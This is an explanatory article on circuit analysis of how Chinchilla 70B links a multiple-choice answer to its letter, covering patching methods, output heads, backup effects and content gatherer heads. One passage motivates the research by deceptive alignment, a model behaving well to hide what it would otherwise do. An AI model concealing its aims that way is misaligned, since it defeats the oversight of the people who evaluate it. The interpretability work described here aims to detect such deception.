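# How language models map a chosen answer to its letter, and whether circuit analysis scaled to 70 billion parameters

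## Multiple-choice prompts and the tools of circuit analysis

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers often test what such a model knows with multiple-choice questions, since a single letter is easy to mark. Researchers use circuit analysis to try to find out how the network arrives at that letter. They look for the circuit, the subset of the model's components and connections that produces a given behaviour, and try to work out what each part computes. Circuit analysis is part of mechanistic interpretability, the wider effort to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Most circuit analysis concerned small language models until Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, used it to study multiple-choice answering in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters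 (the numbers that training adjusts).

### Two jobs in one prompt

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, gave two open models short prompts of the following kind:

```
Question: This door is green. What color is this door?

Options:
(A) red
(B) green
(C) white
(D) black

Answer: (
```

The model's answer is the next token, which is a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark that the model handles as one unit. The right token is B. To produce it, the model has to choose green and output the letter beside it. The letter is the option's label, and the words after it are its answer text. The option's place in the list, in this case second, is its answer position, which stays the same if the letters are swapped.

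The question above gives its own answer away, so the model mostly just has to find the matching letter. Exam questions also require it to know the answer. Lieberum and colleagues took theirs from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of roughly 16,000 questions on subjects from high school biology to professional accounting. One sociology question asks when, according to Marx, religion would disappear. A model has to know that Marx tied this to a socialist revolution, and then find that the revolution is option C. Their prompts ended in an open bracket because, without it, the model may spread its prediction over several almost identical tokens, and a researcher who measures only one of them will misjudge the answer.

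Researchers can score a model on such questions in two ways. In the older method, scoring by answer text, the prompt typically contains the question but not the options. Researchers compute the probability of each answer text as a continuation and count the most probable as the model's choice. In scoring by label, they put all the options in the prompt and compare the probabilities of the letters.

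Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, argued that the older method of scoring each option's text separately had led people to underestimate language models. A text can get a low probability just because its wording is unusual. If the question asks which quotation comes from *Macbeth*, Shakespeare's English lowers the probability of the right option. Researchers correct for this in several ways, such as taking the nth root of the probability of an n-token answer or dividing by the probability the answer would have without the question. But the choice of correction can change which answer scores highest. The older method also never lets the model compare the options with one another, and it needs at least one run per option, while scoring by label needs one run per question.

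Scoring by label has its own weakness, because it assumes the model can do the second job, linking each label to its answer text. Robinson and colleagues called this ability symbol binding ("symbol" is their word for label) and found that models varied greatly in it. When they offered GPT-3 the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, it gave the highest probability to A. When they reversed the list, so that A stood beside French beans, A still got the highest probability.

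To measure the ability, they showed a model each question with its options in every possible order and recorded how often it picked its most frequent answer text. With four options, a model that always outputs A picks each text in 6 of the 24 orders and scores 25%, while one that matches letters to answers perfectly scores 100% even if it always picks the same wrong answer. On 100 science questions, GPT-2 stayed close to 25%. GPT-3 did better, and Codex, a version of GPT-3 with further training on computer code, scored about twice as high as GPT-3. Codex was also more accurate on the same benchmark. GPT-3 got 41.4% by label and 57.4% under the most favourable method of scoring the answer text, while Codex got 83.0% by label and at most 65.6% by text.

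Lieberum and colleagues found a similar split by size within the Chinchilla family. They scored three models on MMLU with five worked examples in each prompt, where guessing gives 25%:

| Parameters | Accuracy by label | Accuracy by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Lieberum and colleagues took the middle row to mean that the 7-billion model has some of the knowledge but cannot handle the labels, though seven points above chance is weak evidence for this. Their second test is more informative because it requires no knowledge. The prompt names a random token and asks which of the four options is identical to it. Only the 70-billion model beat chance. The smaller models did no better than an even spread of probability over the four letters, so they had identified only that the answer should be A, B, C or D. Lieberum and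 colleagues suspected that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is especially hard for a network to learn.

### The parts of a transformer

Chinchilla and the GPT models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at each token position. This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, which every component reads from and adds its output to, and which does no processing itself.

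The components are MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, also called feed-forward layers), which work on each position separately, and attention heads, which move information from one position to another. Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, or 5,120 heads in all.

A head works from three vectors, which it computes from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. Take the final token of the prompt, the open bracket, where the model must predict the label. The head compares the query at that position with the key at each position so far by taking their dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. These scores become attention weights:

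weight on token j = softmax( query at final token · key at token j / √d )

where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax is a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then sums the values, each multiplied by its weight, passes the result through one more matrix and adds it to the residual stream at the final token. So the query and the keys determine where the head looks, and the values determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues stressed that these are separate operations, and one can study either without the other.

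After the last layer the unembedding, a matrix with an entry for every token in the vocabulary, converts the residual stream at the final token into logits. A logit is the score of one possible next token, and a softmax turns all the logits into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logits are a sum as well:

logits = (1/RMS) × unembedding × (initial token vector + outputs of all heads and MLP layers)

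The model rescales the final residual stream by its root mean square (RMS), a measure of the stream's size. If that factor is held fixed, we can calculate how much any single head adds to the logit of B. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) treats this decomposition as a basic tool for locating the components behind a prediction.

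A causal mask keeps every head from looking at later tokens. In the example, the letter B comes before the word green, so the model's computation at the B token cannot depend on the answer text of option B. The model can judge that option only after reading it, at the last word or at the newline that closes the option (the option-end token). The B token can, however, carry information about option A, which the model has already read. By the last label, D, the model has seen three of the four options and could infer by elimination that the fourth is right.

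### Direct effect, total effect and patching

An activation (the output a component produces on a given prompt) can vary with the correct answer even if the model doesn't use it, so researchers alter the activation and see whether the answer changes. Lieberum and colleagues explain the logic with a three-node network in which A feeds B both directly and through C. C is always three times A, and B is the sum of A and C, so when A is 1, C is 3 and B is 4. If someone sets A to 2 and lets the rest respond, C rises to 6 and B to 8. This change of 4 in B is the total effect of A on B. If the new value travels only along the direct connection from A to B, while C still receives the old value, B becomes 2 + 3 = 5, so the direct effect is 1.

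A can have a direct effect on B but no total effect. This would happen if C equaled minus A, because C would then cancel A's direct effect.

In a language model, A might be an attention head, C a later head that reads A's output, and B the logit of the correct letter. One run of the model gives the direct effect of every component, since each effect is that component's own term in the sum above. But the direct effect misses heads that matter only because later heads depend on them. The total effect includes those heads, but computing it requires a separate intervention on each component.

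The usual intervention is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. On a multiple-choice prompt, it works roughly like this. The researcher writes a second version of the door prompt with green at D, runs the model on it and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the original prompt, but overwrites the output of one component, such as one head at the final token, with the saved output. If the logit of D rises at the expense of B, the component carries information about which label to output. The researcher repeats this for every component of interest. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, used such reordered pairs and kept only questions that the model answered correctly in both versions. Lieberum and colleagues instead paired different MMLU questions.

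The effect of a patch depends on how the two prompts differ. Both versions of the door prompt are multiple-choice questions, so a component that only detects the format has the same activation in both, and patching it changes nothing. The direction of the patch also matters. Copying activations from a run with the desired behaviour into a run without it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the component is necessary. Suppose a late head works only if it receives input from both of two earlier heads. Restoring one of them has no effect, but damaging either one breaks the late head. If input from either head were enough, restoring one would make the late head work, and damaging one would have no effect.

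That last case occurs in practice, since some models contain backup heads that take over when the usual head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that the backup heads compensate for about 70% of the loss, so the original head still shows in the results but looks much less important than it is.

Patching shows that a head matters but not what it does. To get a first idea of its role, researchers look at its attention pattern, the weights it puts on each token. A head that always attends from the final token to the right label may have a different role from one that attends to the letter A whatever the question. The weights can mislead, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, because they ignore the size of the vectors they multiply. A weight of 0.9 on a value of length 0.1 contributes less (0.09) than a weight of 0.1 on a value of length 5 (0.5). Lieberum and colleagues therefore multiplied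 each weight by the length of its value vector. The result still shows only where the information comes from, not what the value contains or which property of a key made it match the query.

### The state of the field in early 2023

Elhage and colleagues had worked with transformers of at most two layers, without the MLP layers, which they had much less success in understanding. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then studied heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. They had strong causal evidence for the role of these heads in small attention-only models but relied mainly on correlations for large models. The best-known circuit in a language model was the one Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Its 26 attention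 heads largely account for how the model decides which of two named people is the recipient in a sentence. GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters and 144 heads, while Chinchilla has about 600 times as many parameters and 35 times as many heads.

It was unclear whether the methods would work on much larger models. The survey *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) attributed the few successes so far to "small models, simple tasks, and meticulous effort from human experts", and expert effort is hard to scale up with model size. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, still listed scalability as an unsolved problem.

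The one partial exception was *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, May 2023), which studied how Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, determines whether a price lies between two bounds. It proposed four algorithms that would solve the task and, for each, searched automatically for directions in the model's activations that behaved like the algorithm's variables. Two of the algorithms, both of which check the price against a bound, fitted well. This method tests a hypothesis about what the model computes but does not trace the answer back through particular heads and MLP layers, so the paper left open whether circuit analysis would work at scale.

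Lieberum and colleagues criticised earlier circuit work for its focus on which components matter and how information flows between them, as well as for the size of the models it studied. It had paid less attention to describing that information in enough detail to predict the circuit's behaviour on new kinds of input. A method might well find the important components and trace the flow of information in a large model, yet fail to provide such a description.

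Safety researchers cared whether circuit analysis would scale because the models that worried them were large. Developers train and evaluate models mostly by their behaviour, which is poor evidence about a model that behaves well to conceal what it would otherwise do. Lieberum and colleagues hoped that examining a model's internal reasoning could help detect this possibility, known as deceptive alignment. Elhage and colleagues had hoped, more broadly, to explain existing safety problems and anticipate those of models not yet built. By November 2022, at least five organisations, including DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were working on mechanistic interpretability, according to *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research*, a post by the AI company Conjecture. Neel Nanda, who later took part in the Chinchilla study, told AXRP (2023), an AI safety podcast, that the core of the field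 was understanding a single trained model, even if that took much time and effort.

Multiple-choice answering was a good test of whether circuit analysis works on large models. Matching an answer's text to its letter is an algorithmic task, like the tasks where circuit analysis had already worked. But the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla could not do it, so a study of that smaller model would have found no working circuit to trace.

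## Finding the parts of Chinchilla 70B that raise the correct letter

Lieberum and colleagues tested three Chinchilla models and had to analyze the largest because only it could match an answer to its letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues later found that much smaller models from other developers could also do this, so the task does not generally require 70 billion parameters.

DeepMind had trained Chinchilla to test a rule for dividing a fixed amount of computing power between model size and training text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) concluded that the number of parameters and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate, and that existing models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Chinchilla took as much computing power to train as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but it had a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion parameters and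 was trained on far more text, 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and needed less computing power to run. According to its model card, DeepMind would not release it publicly.

Lieberum and colleagues used six MMLU subjects on which Chinchilla did particularly well, because they assumed the circuit would be easier to find there. When a model can't answer a question, it has no correct choice to turn into a letter, so a search for the components that raise the correct letter would mostly pick up noise. The researchers also dropped the five worked examples, so each prompt contained a one-line introduction and a single question. They left the question of how the model finds the correct answer text for future work.

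### One score per component

The search started with components that directly affect the correct letter's logit. These components must write at the final token, because information at an earlier position needs an attention head to carry it there. That left 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, or 5,200 candidates in total. Measuring their total effects by patching would have taken 665,600 runs for 128 pairs of prompts, while measuring their direct effects took 128 runs, one per prompt.

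The shortcut holds the RMS of the final residual stream fixed. Lieberum and colleagues found that patching a single component changed the RMS little, because the last few layers supply most of it. They warned that the approximation could fail if the outputs of those last layers were set to zero.

For each component and each letter X, they computed

contribution to X = (1/RMS) × (unembedding row for X) · (component's output at the final token)

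A contribution of 1.0 to B means little by itself. If the component also adds 1.0 to the logit of every other token, the softmax gives exactly the same probabilities as before. So they subtracted the component's average contribution to the four letters:

net direct effect on X = contribution to X − mean contribution to A, B, C and D

Suppose that B is correct and that a head contributes 0.2 to A, 1.0 to B, 0.1 to C and 0.3 to D (these numbers are invented). The mean is 0.4, so the head's net direct effect on B is 0.6. Here is the same head beside three other invented components:

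| Component | A | B | C | D | Mean | Net effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head above | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Raises only B | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Lowers the other letters | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Raises all four letters | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The score does not distinguish raising B from lowering the other letters. This doesn't matter if we only care about the choice among the four letters, since both give B the same advantage. But the score misses an important effect, shown in the bottom row. A component that adds 2.0 to every letter scores zero, even though it makes the model much more likely to answer with a letter instead of some other token.

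Lieberum and colleagues subtracted the component's mean contribution to the four letters because they wanted to know how the model picks the right letter, not how it recognises that a letter should come next. Subtracting the mean over the whole vocabulary would also have counted components that help with the second task. They found several of these while exploring but left them out of the analysis, and wrote that a full investigation would need to cover both tasks.

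### Forty-five output nodes

They then averaged each component's net direct effect on the correct letter over 128 randomly chosen prompts. A few components had fairly large effects, and many more had small ones. The top 45, which we call output nodes, accounted for 80% of the summed positive effect. They consist of 32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers.

Lieberum and colleagues left components with a consistently negative effect out of the total used to calculate the 80%. If the positive effects added up to 10 logits and the negative ones to −4 (again invented numbers), the 45 nodes would supply 8 logits, more than the model's final advantage of 6 for the correct letter. The 80% therefore measures how concentrated the support for the correct letter is. It does not mean that the other 5,155 components account for only a fifth of the positive and negative effects combined.

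The count of 45 also mixes units of very different sizes. An MLP layer in Chinchilla has 32,768 neurons, so the 13 in the count contain about 426,000. Lieberum and colleagues treated each layer as a single node and acknowledged that this hides which neurons are active and what each one does.

The number may depend more on the design of the attention layers than on scale. *Architecture, Not Scale* compared circuits in the Pythia and Qwen2.5 model families and found them far more concentrated in models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share the same keys and values, than in models of similar size with standard attention.

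Most of the 13 MLP layers contributed strongly when one or two particular letters were correct, and had little effect or even a harmful one when another letter was, a pattern that averaging over prompts hides. Unless the random sample was badly uneven, the output of these layers must depend on the answer and can't be just a fixed bias toward one letter. A component that always adds 1.0 to A and nothing to the others has a net effect on the correct letter of +0.75 when A is correct and −0.25 when B, C or D is. If each letter is correct equally often, these effects average to zero, and the component would not make the list. Since each layer covers only part of the task, the model's general ability seems to come partly from components that are not general themselves.

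Lieberum and colleagues patched all 45 nodes together to test whether they are enough to determine the answer, which direct effects don't show. Suppose the answer to a sociology question is C and the answer to a law question is A. They would run the model on the law question, replace the 45 nodes' outputs with those from the sociology question, and check whether the model now answered C. They measured the loss, which is the negative log probability of C among all tokens, and the accuracy, which is how often C had a higher probability than the other three letters.

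Lieberum and colleagues compared these scores with those from an ordinary run on the sociology question, and with the same run scored against the law question's letter. The second comparison shows what scores to expect when the model's answer is unrelated to the target. With 128 prompts for each correct letter, the 45 patched nodes recovered most of the loss and accuracy. In a post about the study, the researchers wrote that "nothing fundamentally broke at scale".

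So fewer than 1% of the candidates carry enough information to change the model's answer, but that does not make them the whole circuit. Any set of components will pass the test if all the relevant information has to go through it, even if the set leaves out the earlier components that worked out the answer. Lieberum and colleagues called such a set a cross-section of the circuit. When they analysed their knowledge-free test, in which the model only has to find a matching token, they found largely the same nodes. This is some evidence that these components are used to choose the letter rather than to recall facts about sociology or law.

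### Nodes with less effect than they should have

Next, Lieberum and colleagues patched the 45 nodes one at a time to measure the total effect of each. If no later component reacted to the patch, the total effect should be somewhat larger than the direct effect. For example, suppose that on the other prompt, where A is correct, the head with a net direct effect of 0.6 on B has a net effect of −0.2 on B. Swapping in its output from the first prompt should raise B by 0.8, because the swap adds the 0.6 and removes the −0.2.

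The total effects matched the direct effects only loosely. The two nodes with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, while head 18 in layer 24 had a small direct effect and a very large total effect. This head's total effect is large because later heads use its output to work out which letter to attend to, so most of its influence reaches the logits through them.

The effects also varied widely between prompts. Over 1,024 prompts, head 26 in layer 30 had a median total effect of zero but a substantial effect on some of them. On prompts where B was correct, almost all of the 45 nodes had a negative total effect, meaning that bringing in a node's output from a prompt with the answer B made B less likely relative to the other letters. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that they were not sure why and that this was inconsistent with their other results.

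A node with a high direct effect but no total effect may be a false positive. Lieberum and colleagues recommended dropping such nodes in principle, but kept them because the total effects were too erratic to use as a filter. The 45 nodes on the list are therefore the ones with the highest direct effects, and some of them may make little difference to the final answer.

### Backup, calibration and normalisation

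Lieberum and colleagues suggested several possible explanations for the mismatch. Later parts of the model might calibrate its confidence by weakening logits that are too strong, though the team said it had not investigated this. Other components might act as backups and compensate for a patched node. Mixing activations from two different prompts, or holding the RMS fixed when calculating the direct effects, could also have unintended effects. Later components had room to react, since the head with the largest direct effect is in layer 40 of 80.

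McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), three of whom had also worked on the multiple-choice study, found both backup and something like calibration in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as an unfinished sentence about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Replacing an important layer should lower the logit of the model's preferred token by at least as much as the layer had directly added, and by more if later layers depended on it. For most layers, the logit fell by less than the layer had directly added.

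There were two reasons. After the team replaced an attention layer, a later attention layer could contribute more than before, and the late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the model's top token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Wang and colleagues, who found the first backup heads in GPT-2 small, suspected that they come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues ruled out dropout as a necessary cause, because their model was trained without it. Their evidence makes both guesses about the 70-billion model more plausible, but it is about whole layers and comes from a different task and a model that can't answer multiple-choice questions by letter. They also left open whether the late MLP layers adjust confidence in general.

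*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) later found that some neurons in the final layer regulate confidence. They write in directions that the unembedding almost ignores, but they change the size of the residual stream and so, through normalisation, the scale of all the logits. This lowers the model's confidence while hardly changing its prediction. If Chinchilla has neurons like this, a search by direct effect would give them a score close to zero.

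A component's contribution may also shrink because the next layer partly cancels it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite, 0 means unrelated). This happened without any patching. In Llama 3.1 8B it was especially frequent on numbers and punctuation, including the open bracket, which is also the final token of the Chinchilla prompts. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the effect, so we can't assume that Chinchilla has it.

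Normalisation can hide a component's effect even if no other component reacts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the outputs of single attention heads in several model families while the models read ordinary text. This tends to shrink the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else in the stream grows. For example, suppose the correct token has a logit of 20, a head supplies 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes the rest 2% larger. The remaining 19.5 becomes 19.89, so the logit falls by only 0.11 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this effect makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treated the number as a rough guide.

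The same arithmetic suggests that normalisation matters less for the Chinchilla results. Lieberum and colleagues measured how far a letter's logit was above the mean for the four letters, rather than the whole logit. If this difference is 3, increasing it by 2% adds only 0.06. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) also measured a gap between competing answers, and found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

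Ahmad and colleagues doubt that backup components switch on at all. They asked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for about half of the verdict. They then moved these neurons' activations step by step from the value for a true statement to the value for a false one, or the reverse, instead of deleting the neurons. Of 81 later directions in the models' activations, 68 responded in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switches on when the signal disappears should contribute the same amount up to some point and then jump. For 52 of the 68, the response worked against the change. On this view, the compensating components already hold back the main neurons' signal in the intact model, and hold it back less when the signal weakens.

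This affects how to interpret the low total effects of Chinchilla's two strongest nodes. Lieberum and colleagues worried that backup behaviour might occur only under patching. If Ahmad and colleagues are right that it is a normal part of the model's computation, later components would always cancel some of what these nodes add, and the total effect would be the better measure of how much the two nodes matter.

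Ahmad and colleagues' evidence covers one task, with the answer read at a single token, and it does not rule out backup elsewhere. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates repair due to weaker suppression from repair due to other components contributing more. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the extra contributions made up 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. When twenty or more were removed, the extra contributions were at least twice as large as the effect of weaker suppression. They could still follow a fixed rule of the kind Ahmad and colleagues describe, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

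Backup heads are also hard to find one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by how much damage removing each one caused, and the eight known backup heads ranked near the bottom. When it removed the three main heads first, the same eight ranked near the top. The search in Chinchilla started from direct effects in the intact model, so it too could have missed heads that matter only when others fail.

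Rushing and Nanda thought that circuit analysis could tolerate most of this repair, because it only has to determine whether a component is important. A few components are far more important than the rest, so a partial repair will seldom change which ones they are. The risk is greatest for borderline components, which researchers may wrongly include or exclude. In Chinchilla, these would be the nodes near the 80% cut-off. The joint patch is also safer than the single ones, because it replaces all 45 outputs at once and leaves no output node promoting the old answer.

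But these explanations do not account for the prompts where B is correct. If later components cancel strong signals, or the model rescales its residual stream, A, C and D should be affected in the same way as B. Lieberum and colleagues suggested backup behaviour as a possible reason but did not report a test of it, and researchers outside DeepMind can't test it because they have no access to the model.

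## The types of attention head and the path from answer text to letter

The 45 output nodes include 32 attention heads, which Lieberum and colleagues sorted by where each one attends from the final token. They used value-weighted attention (each attention weight times the length of its value vector), which is closely related to a measure that *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed. For each head, they plotted the average value-weighted attention on the one-line introduction, the four labels and the last tokens of the prompt. For all other positions they plotted only the largest value, so a head that spread its attention thinly over the question would be hard to spot.

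### Four groups of output heads

They found four groups, plus three heads that fitted none of them:

| Group | Heads | Where they attend from the final token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter | 6 | The label of the correct option |
| Uniform | 3 | All four labels, about equally |
| Single letter | 9 | Mostly one fixed label |
| Amplification | 11 | The last few tokens of the prompt |
| Miscellaneous | 3 | Other patterns |

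A correct letter head attends to the letter of the correct answer, whichever letter that is. Only six of the 32 heads do this, but they include head 62 in layer 40 (L40 H62), which has the largest direct effect of any head.

The amplification heads are the largest group. They are late in the network and attend to the end of the prompt, where earlier heads have already written information about the answer. Lieberum and colleagues inferred that these heads collect that information at the final token and strengthen it, hence the name. For example, a head could read a vector that favours B and add another in the same direction. The researchers did not test this inference, and the same attention pattern would fit a head that converts the information into a different form, such as from a place in the list into a letter.

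The uniform and single letter heads are harder to explain, because their attention hardly seems to depend on the answer. Suppose a head always attends to B in the door question, where the options are red, green, white and black. The value at the B token can show whether red is right, but if red is wrong, it can't show which of the other three is right. A head that always attends to C can at best identify A or B as the answer, but it can't tell C from D. Only D comes late enough for the model to settle the answer by elimination, so a single letter head that attends to A, B or C can't solve the task by itself.

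Still, the output of these heads probably varies with the answer. As with the output MLP layers, a fixed boost to one letter or an equal boost to all four would average out to a net direct effect of about zero. So either their attention shifts somewhat with the answer or their values do.

If the attention shifts, the groups overlap, and there are signs of overlap. Lieberum and colleagues warned that the boundaries are not sharp. The team's post about the study mentions an "attend to B if it is correct" head, which is a correct letter head for only one letter. In a comment there, a team member suspected that some letter-specialised heads are "proto-correct-letter-heads", but the team never investigated this. Wiegreffe and colleagues also found heads with letter-specific roles in open models smaller than Chinchilla.

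If the values vary instead, several heads could solve the task together. One head could attend to B and raise A when A is right. Another could attend to C and raise B when B is right. A third could attend to D, raise C when C is right, and raise D when all three earlier options are wrong. Their summed output would always favour the right letter.

Lieberum and colleagues suggested that the single letter heads might be a case of attention head superposition, in which one function is spread over several heads and each head takes part in several functions. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) gives a theoretical example with three tasks compressed into two heads, but notes that the researchers who proposed the idea in 2023 later doubted their own toy example. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) provides better evidence that functions can be spread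 over heads. It broke attention layers down into simpler units and found that about 25% of them were spread over more than one head. This makes the idea more plausible for Chinchilla, but it is not evidence about the single letter heads.

### Labels come before their answer texts

A transformer could match an answer to its letter in two steps. If the right answer is option B, "green", one head copies the letter B forward to the position of "green", which the causal mask allows because B comes first. At the final token, another head finds the right answer text, "green", and copies the B stored there. Induction heads work in a similar way.

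Lieberum and colleagues thought this was a natural mechanism to expect, but their output heads attended to labels instead of answer texts, except for two of the 32, L24 H18 and L28 H23. The B token comes before its answer text, so under the causal mask it can't contain the information that option B is green. A correct letter head therefore can't choose a label by comparing answer texts. Its query must already specify something the label does hold, such as its letter or place in the list, so some other component must first bring the decision to the final token.

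The key at a label cannot contain the answer text that follows it. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that adopted the names of these head types, wrongly describes that key as containing both the letter and its answer text, which the head then matches against the answer text in its query.

The labels themselves could still reveal the answer, because a label can record whether an earlier option was correct. Lieberum and colleagues described an algorithm that uses this. A head gives no attention to a label if the correct option has already appeared. Otherwise, the label's score before the softmax grows with the number of wrong options before it. If C is correct and each wrong option adds 3 to the score (an invented number), the result is:

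| Label | Wrong options before it | Correct option before it? | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | No | 0 | 0.2% |
| B | 1 | No | 3 | 4.7% |
| C | 2 | No | 6 | 95.0% |
| D | 2 | Yes | Very low | 0% |

The head then copies the letter C. The algorithm also works for the other answers. If A is correct, the head ignores every later label and attends only to A. If D is correct, D has three wrong options before it and gets the highest score.

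In the algorithm above, the keys carry the answer and change from question to question while the query can always be the same, whereas in the account based on the causal mask, the query carries the answer and the keys can stay the same. Lieberum and colleagues tested the six correct letter heads and found that the keys alone carried no signal about which letter was right.

They did think that L30 H45, one of the three miscellaneous heads, might use a variant of the algorithm. One of the three attends to the label after the correct one, which is the first label that can record that the correct option has appeared. If that head only copied the letter it attends to, it would promote the wrong letter, so its values would have to hold something else, such as the identity of the previous label.

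Labels in other models do seem to hold such a record. Wong and colleagues plotted the activations at the label tokens of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B along the two directions in which the activations varied most. The activations formed a cluster for each label. Within each cluster, those that followed a correct option were separate from those that followed a wrong one, most clearly in the middle layers.

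The separation was less clear on school science questions than on colour questions like the one about the door. In the colour questions, the right option repeats a word from the question, so the model may have detected only the repetition. Wong and colleagues also did not test whether any head uses the record at the label tokens. A model could use more than one signal. For example, a comment under the Chinchilla team's post suggested that a model might use "has two incorrect answers before it" alongside the letter and its place in the list.

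### Tracing the queries back to the answer text

Lieberum and colleagues next looked for the components that set the queries of the correct letter heads. They used path patching, which Wang and colleagues had introduced in their study of GPT-2 small. Ordinary activation patching changes a component's output for all later components, whereas path patching changes it only for the ones the researcher chooses. Wang and colleagues had used it to find four heads that write into the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output. Those four direct the copying heads away from the name that appears twice.

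The residual stream makes this easy to do, because the input to any head is a sum of earlier outputs. Take again the law question with the answer A and the sociology question with the answer C. To test whether an earlier component X tells a correct letter head where to attend, the researcher runs the law question and changes only the input to that head's query:

new query input = old query input − X's output on the law question + X's output on the sociology question

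The keys and values stay the same. If X carries the decision, the correct letter head should now attend less to A and more to C.

Lieberum and colleagues did this for each correct letter head and every earlier component at the final token. They then examined the components whose effect on attention to the correct label was above the 99.5th percentile. About 2,600 components come before layer 40, so roughly 13 would pass this cut-off for L40 H62. A percentile cut-off always selects some components, even if all the effects are small. It is better evidence that one component, L24 H18, stood out for its large and consistent effect. This is the head whose total effect far exceeded its direct effect.

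Six heads had the strongest effects on the queries. Three of them, L19 H51, L24 H18 and L26 H20, attend to the last tokens of the correct answer text, and Lieberum and colleagues called them content gatherers. These heads sometimes split their attention between the ends of several options, which may reflect uncertainty about the answer. The study's plots also label L28 H23 a content gatherer, although it is not among the six, so the group's membership is not quite settled.

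L26 H32, L32 H26 and L35 H56 attend mostly to the last two tokens of the prompt, much like the amplification heads. Lieberum and colleagues speculated that they clean up or amplify what the content gatherers write there. The order of the layers mostly allows this, but L26 H32 can't read the output of L26 H20 because heads in the same layer work in parallel.

Despite their name, content gatherer heads must carry more than the answer text. The correct letter heads match their query against the labels, and a query containing only "green" would have nothing to match there. An MLP layer at the final token can't turn "green" into B or "second in the list" on its own, because it works on one position and has no access to the options. Path patching also put the gatherers' output straight into the query, with no other component in between, so that output must already contain something that distinguishes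 the labels. The simplest explanation is that an earlier head copies the letter or its place in the list to the end of the answer text, and the content gatherer carries it from there to the final token.

If so, the two-step mechanism that the output heads seemed to rule out may still occur earlier in the circuit. The model would store the letter or its position with the answer text, fetch it from there, and then use it to find the label instead of outputting the letter directly. Lieberum and colleagues did not examine what the gatherers' values contain, so this remains an inference.

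### How a label comes to hold its own letter

The query explains why a correct letter head attends to B. For the head to raise the logit of B, its value at that position must also encode the letter in a form the head can copy.

Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each correct letter head would raise a label's logit, relative to the other three, if it gave that label its full attention. To do this, they multiplied the residual stream at the label by the head's value and output matrices, then by the unembedding, and divided by the RMS. They repeated the calculation at different depths and found that the effect grew steadily with each layer.

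They then applied the same calculation to the separate outputs of the attention heads and MLP layers at the label positions. Almost all of the effect came from MLP layers, mostly after layer 15, though the first attention layer may also contribute. The contributions were about the same whichever answer was correct, but they differed between the correct letter heads, so these heads read the letter's identity from partly different directions in the residual stream.

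Lieberum and colleagues called these layers "symbol binding MLPs". The name is confusing because the layers can't link the label to its answer text at the label position. They only strengthen the information that this token is a B. They also function differently from the 13 MLP layers among the output nodes, which write at the final token and mostly favour one or two letters.

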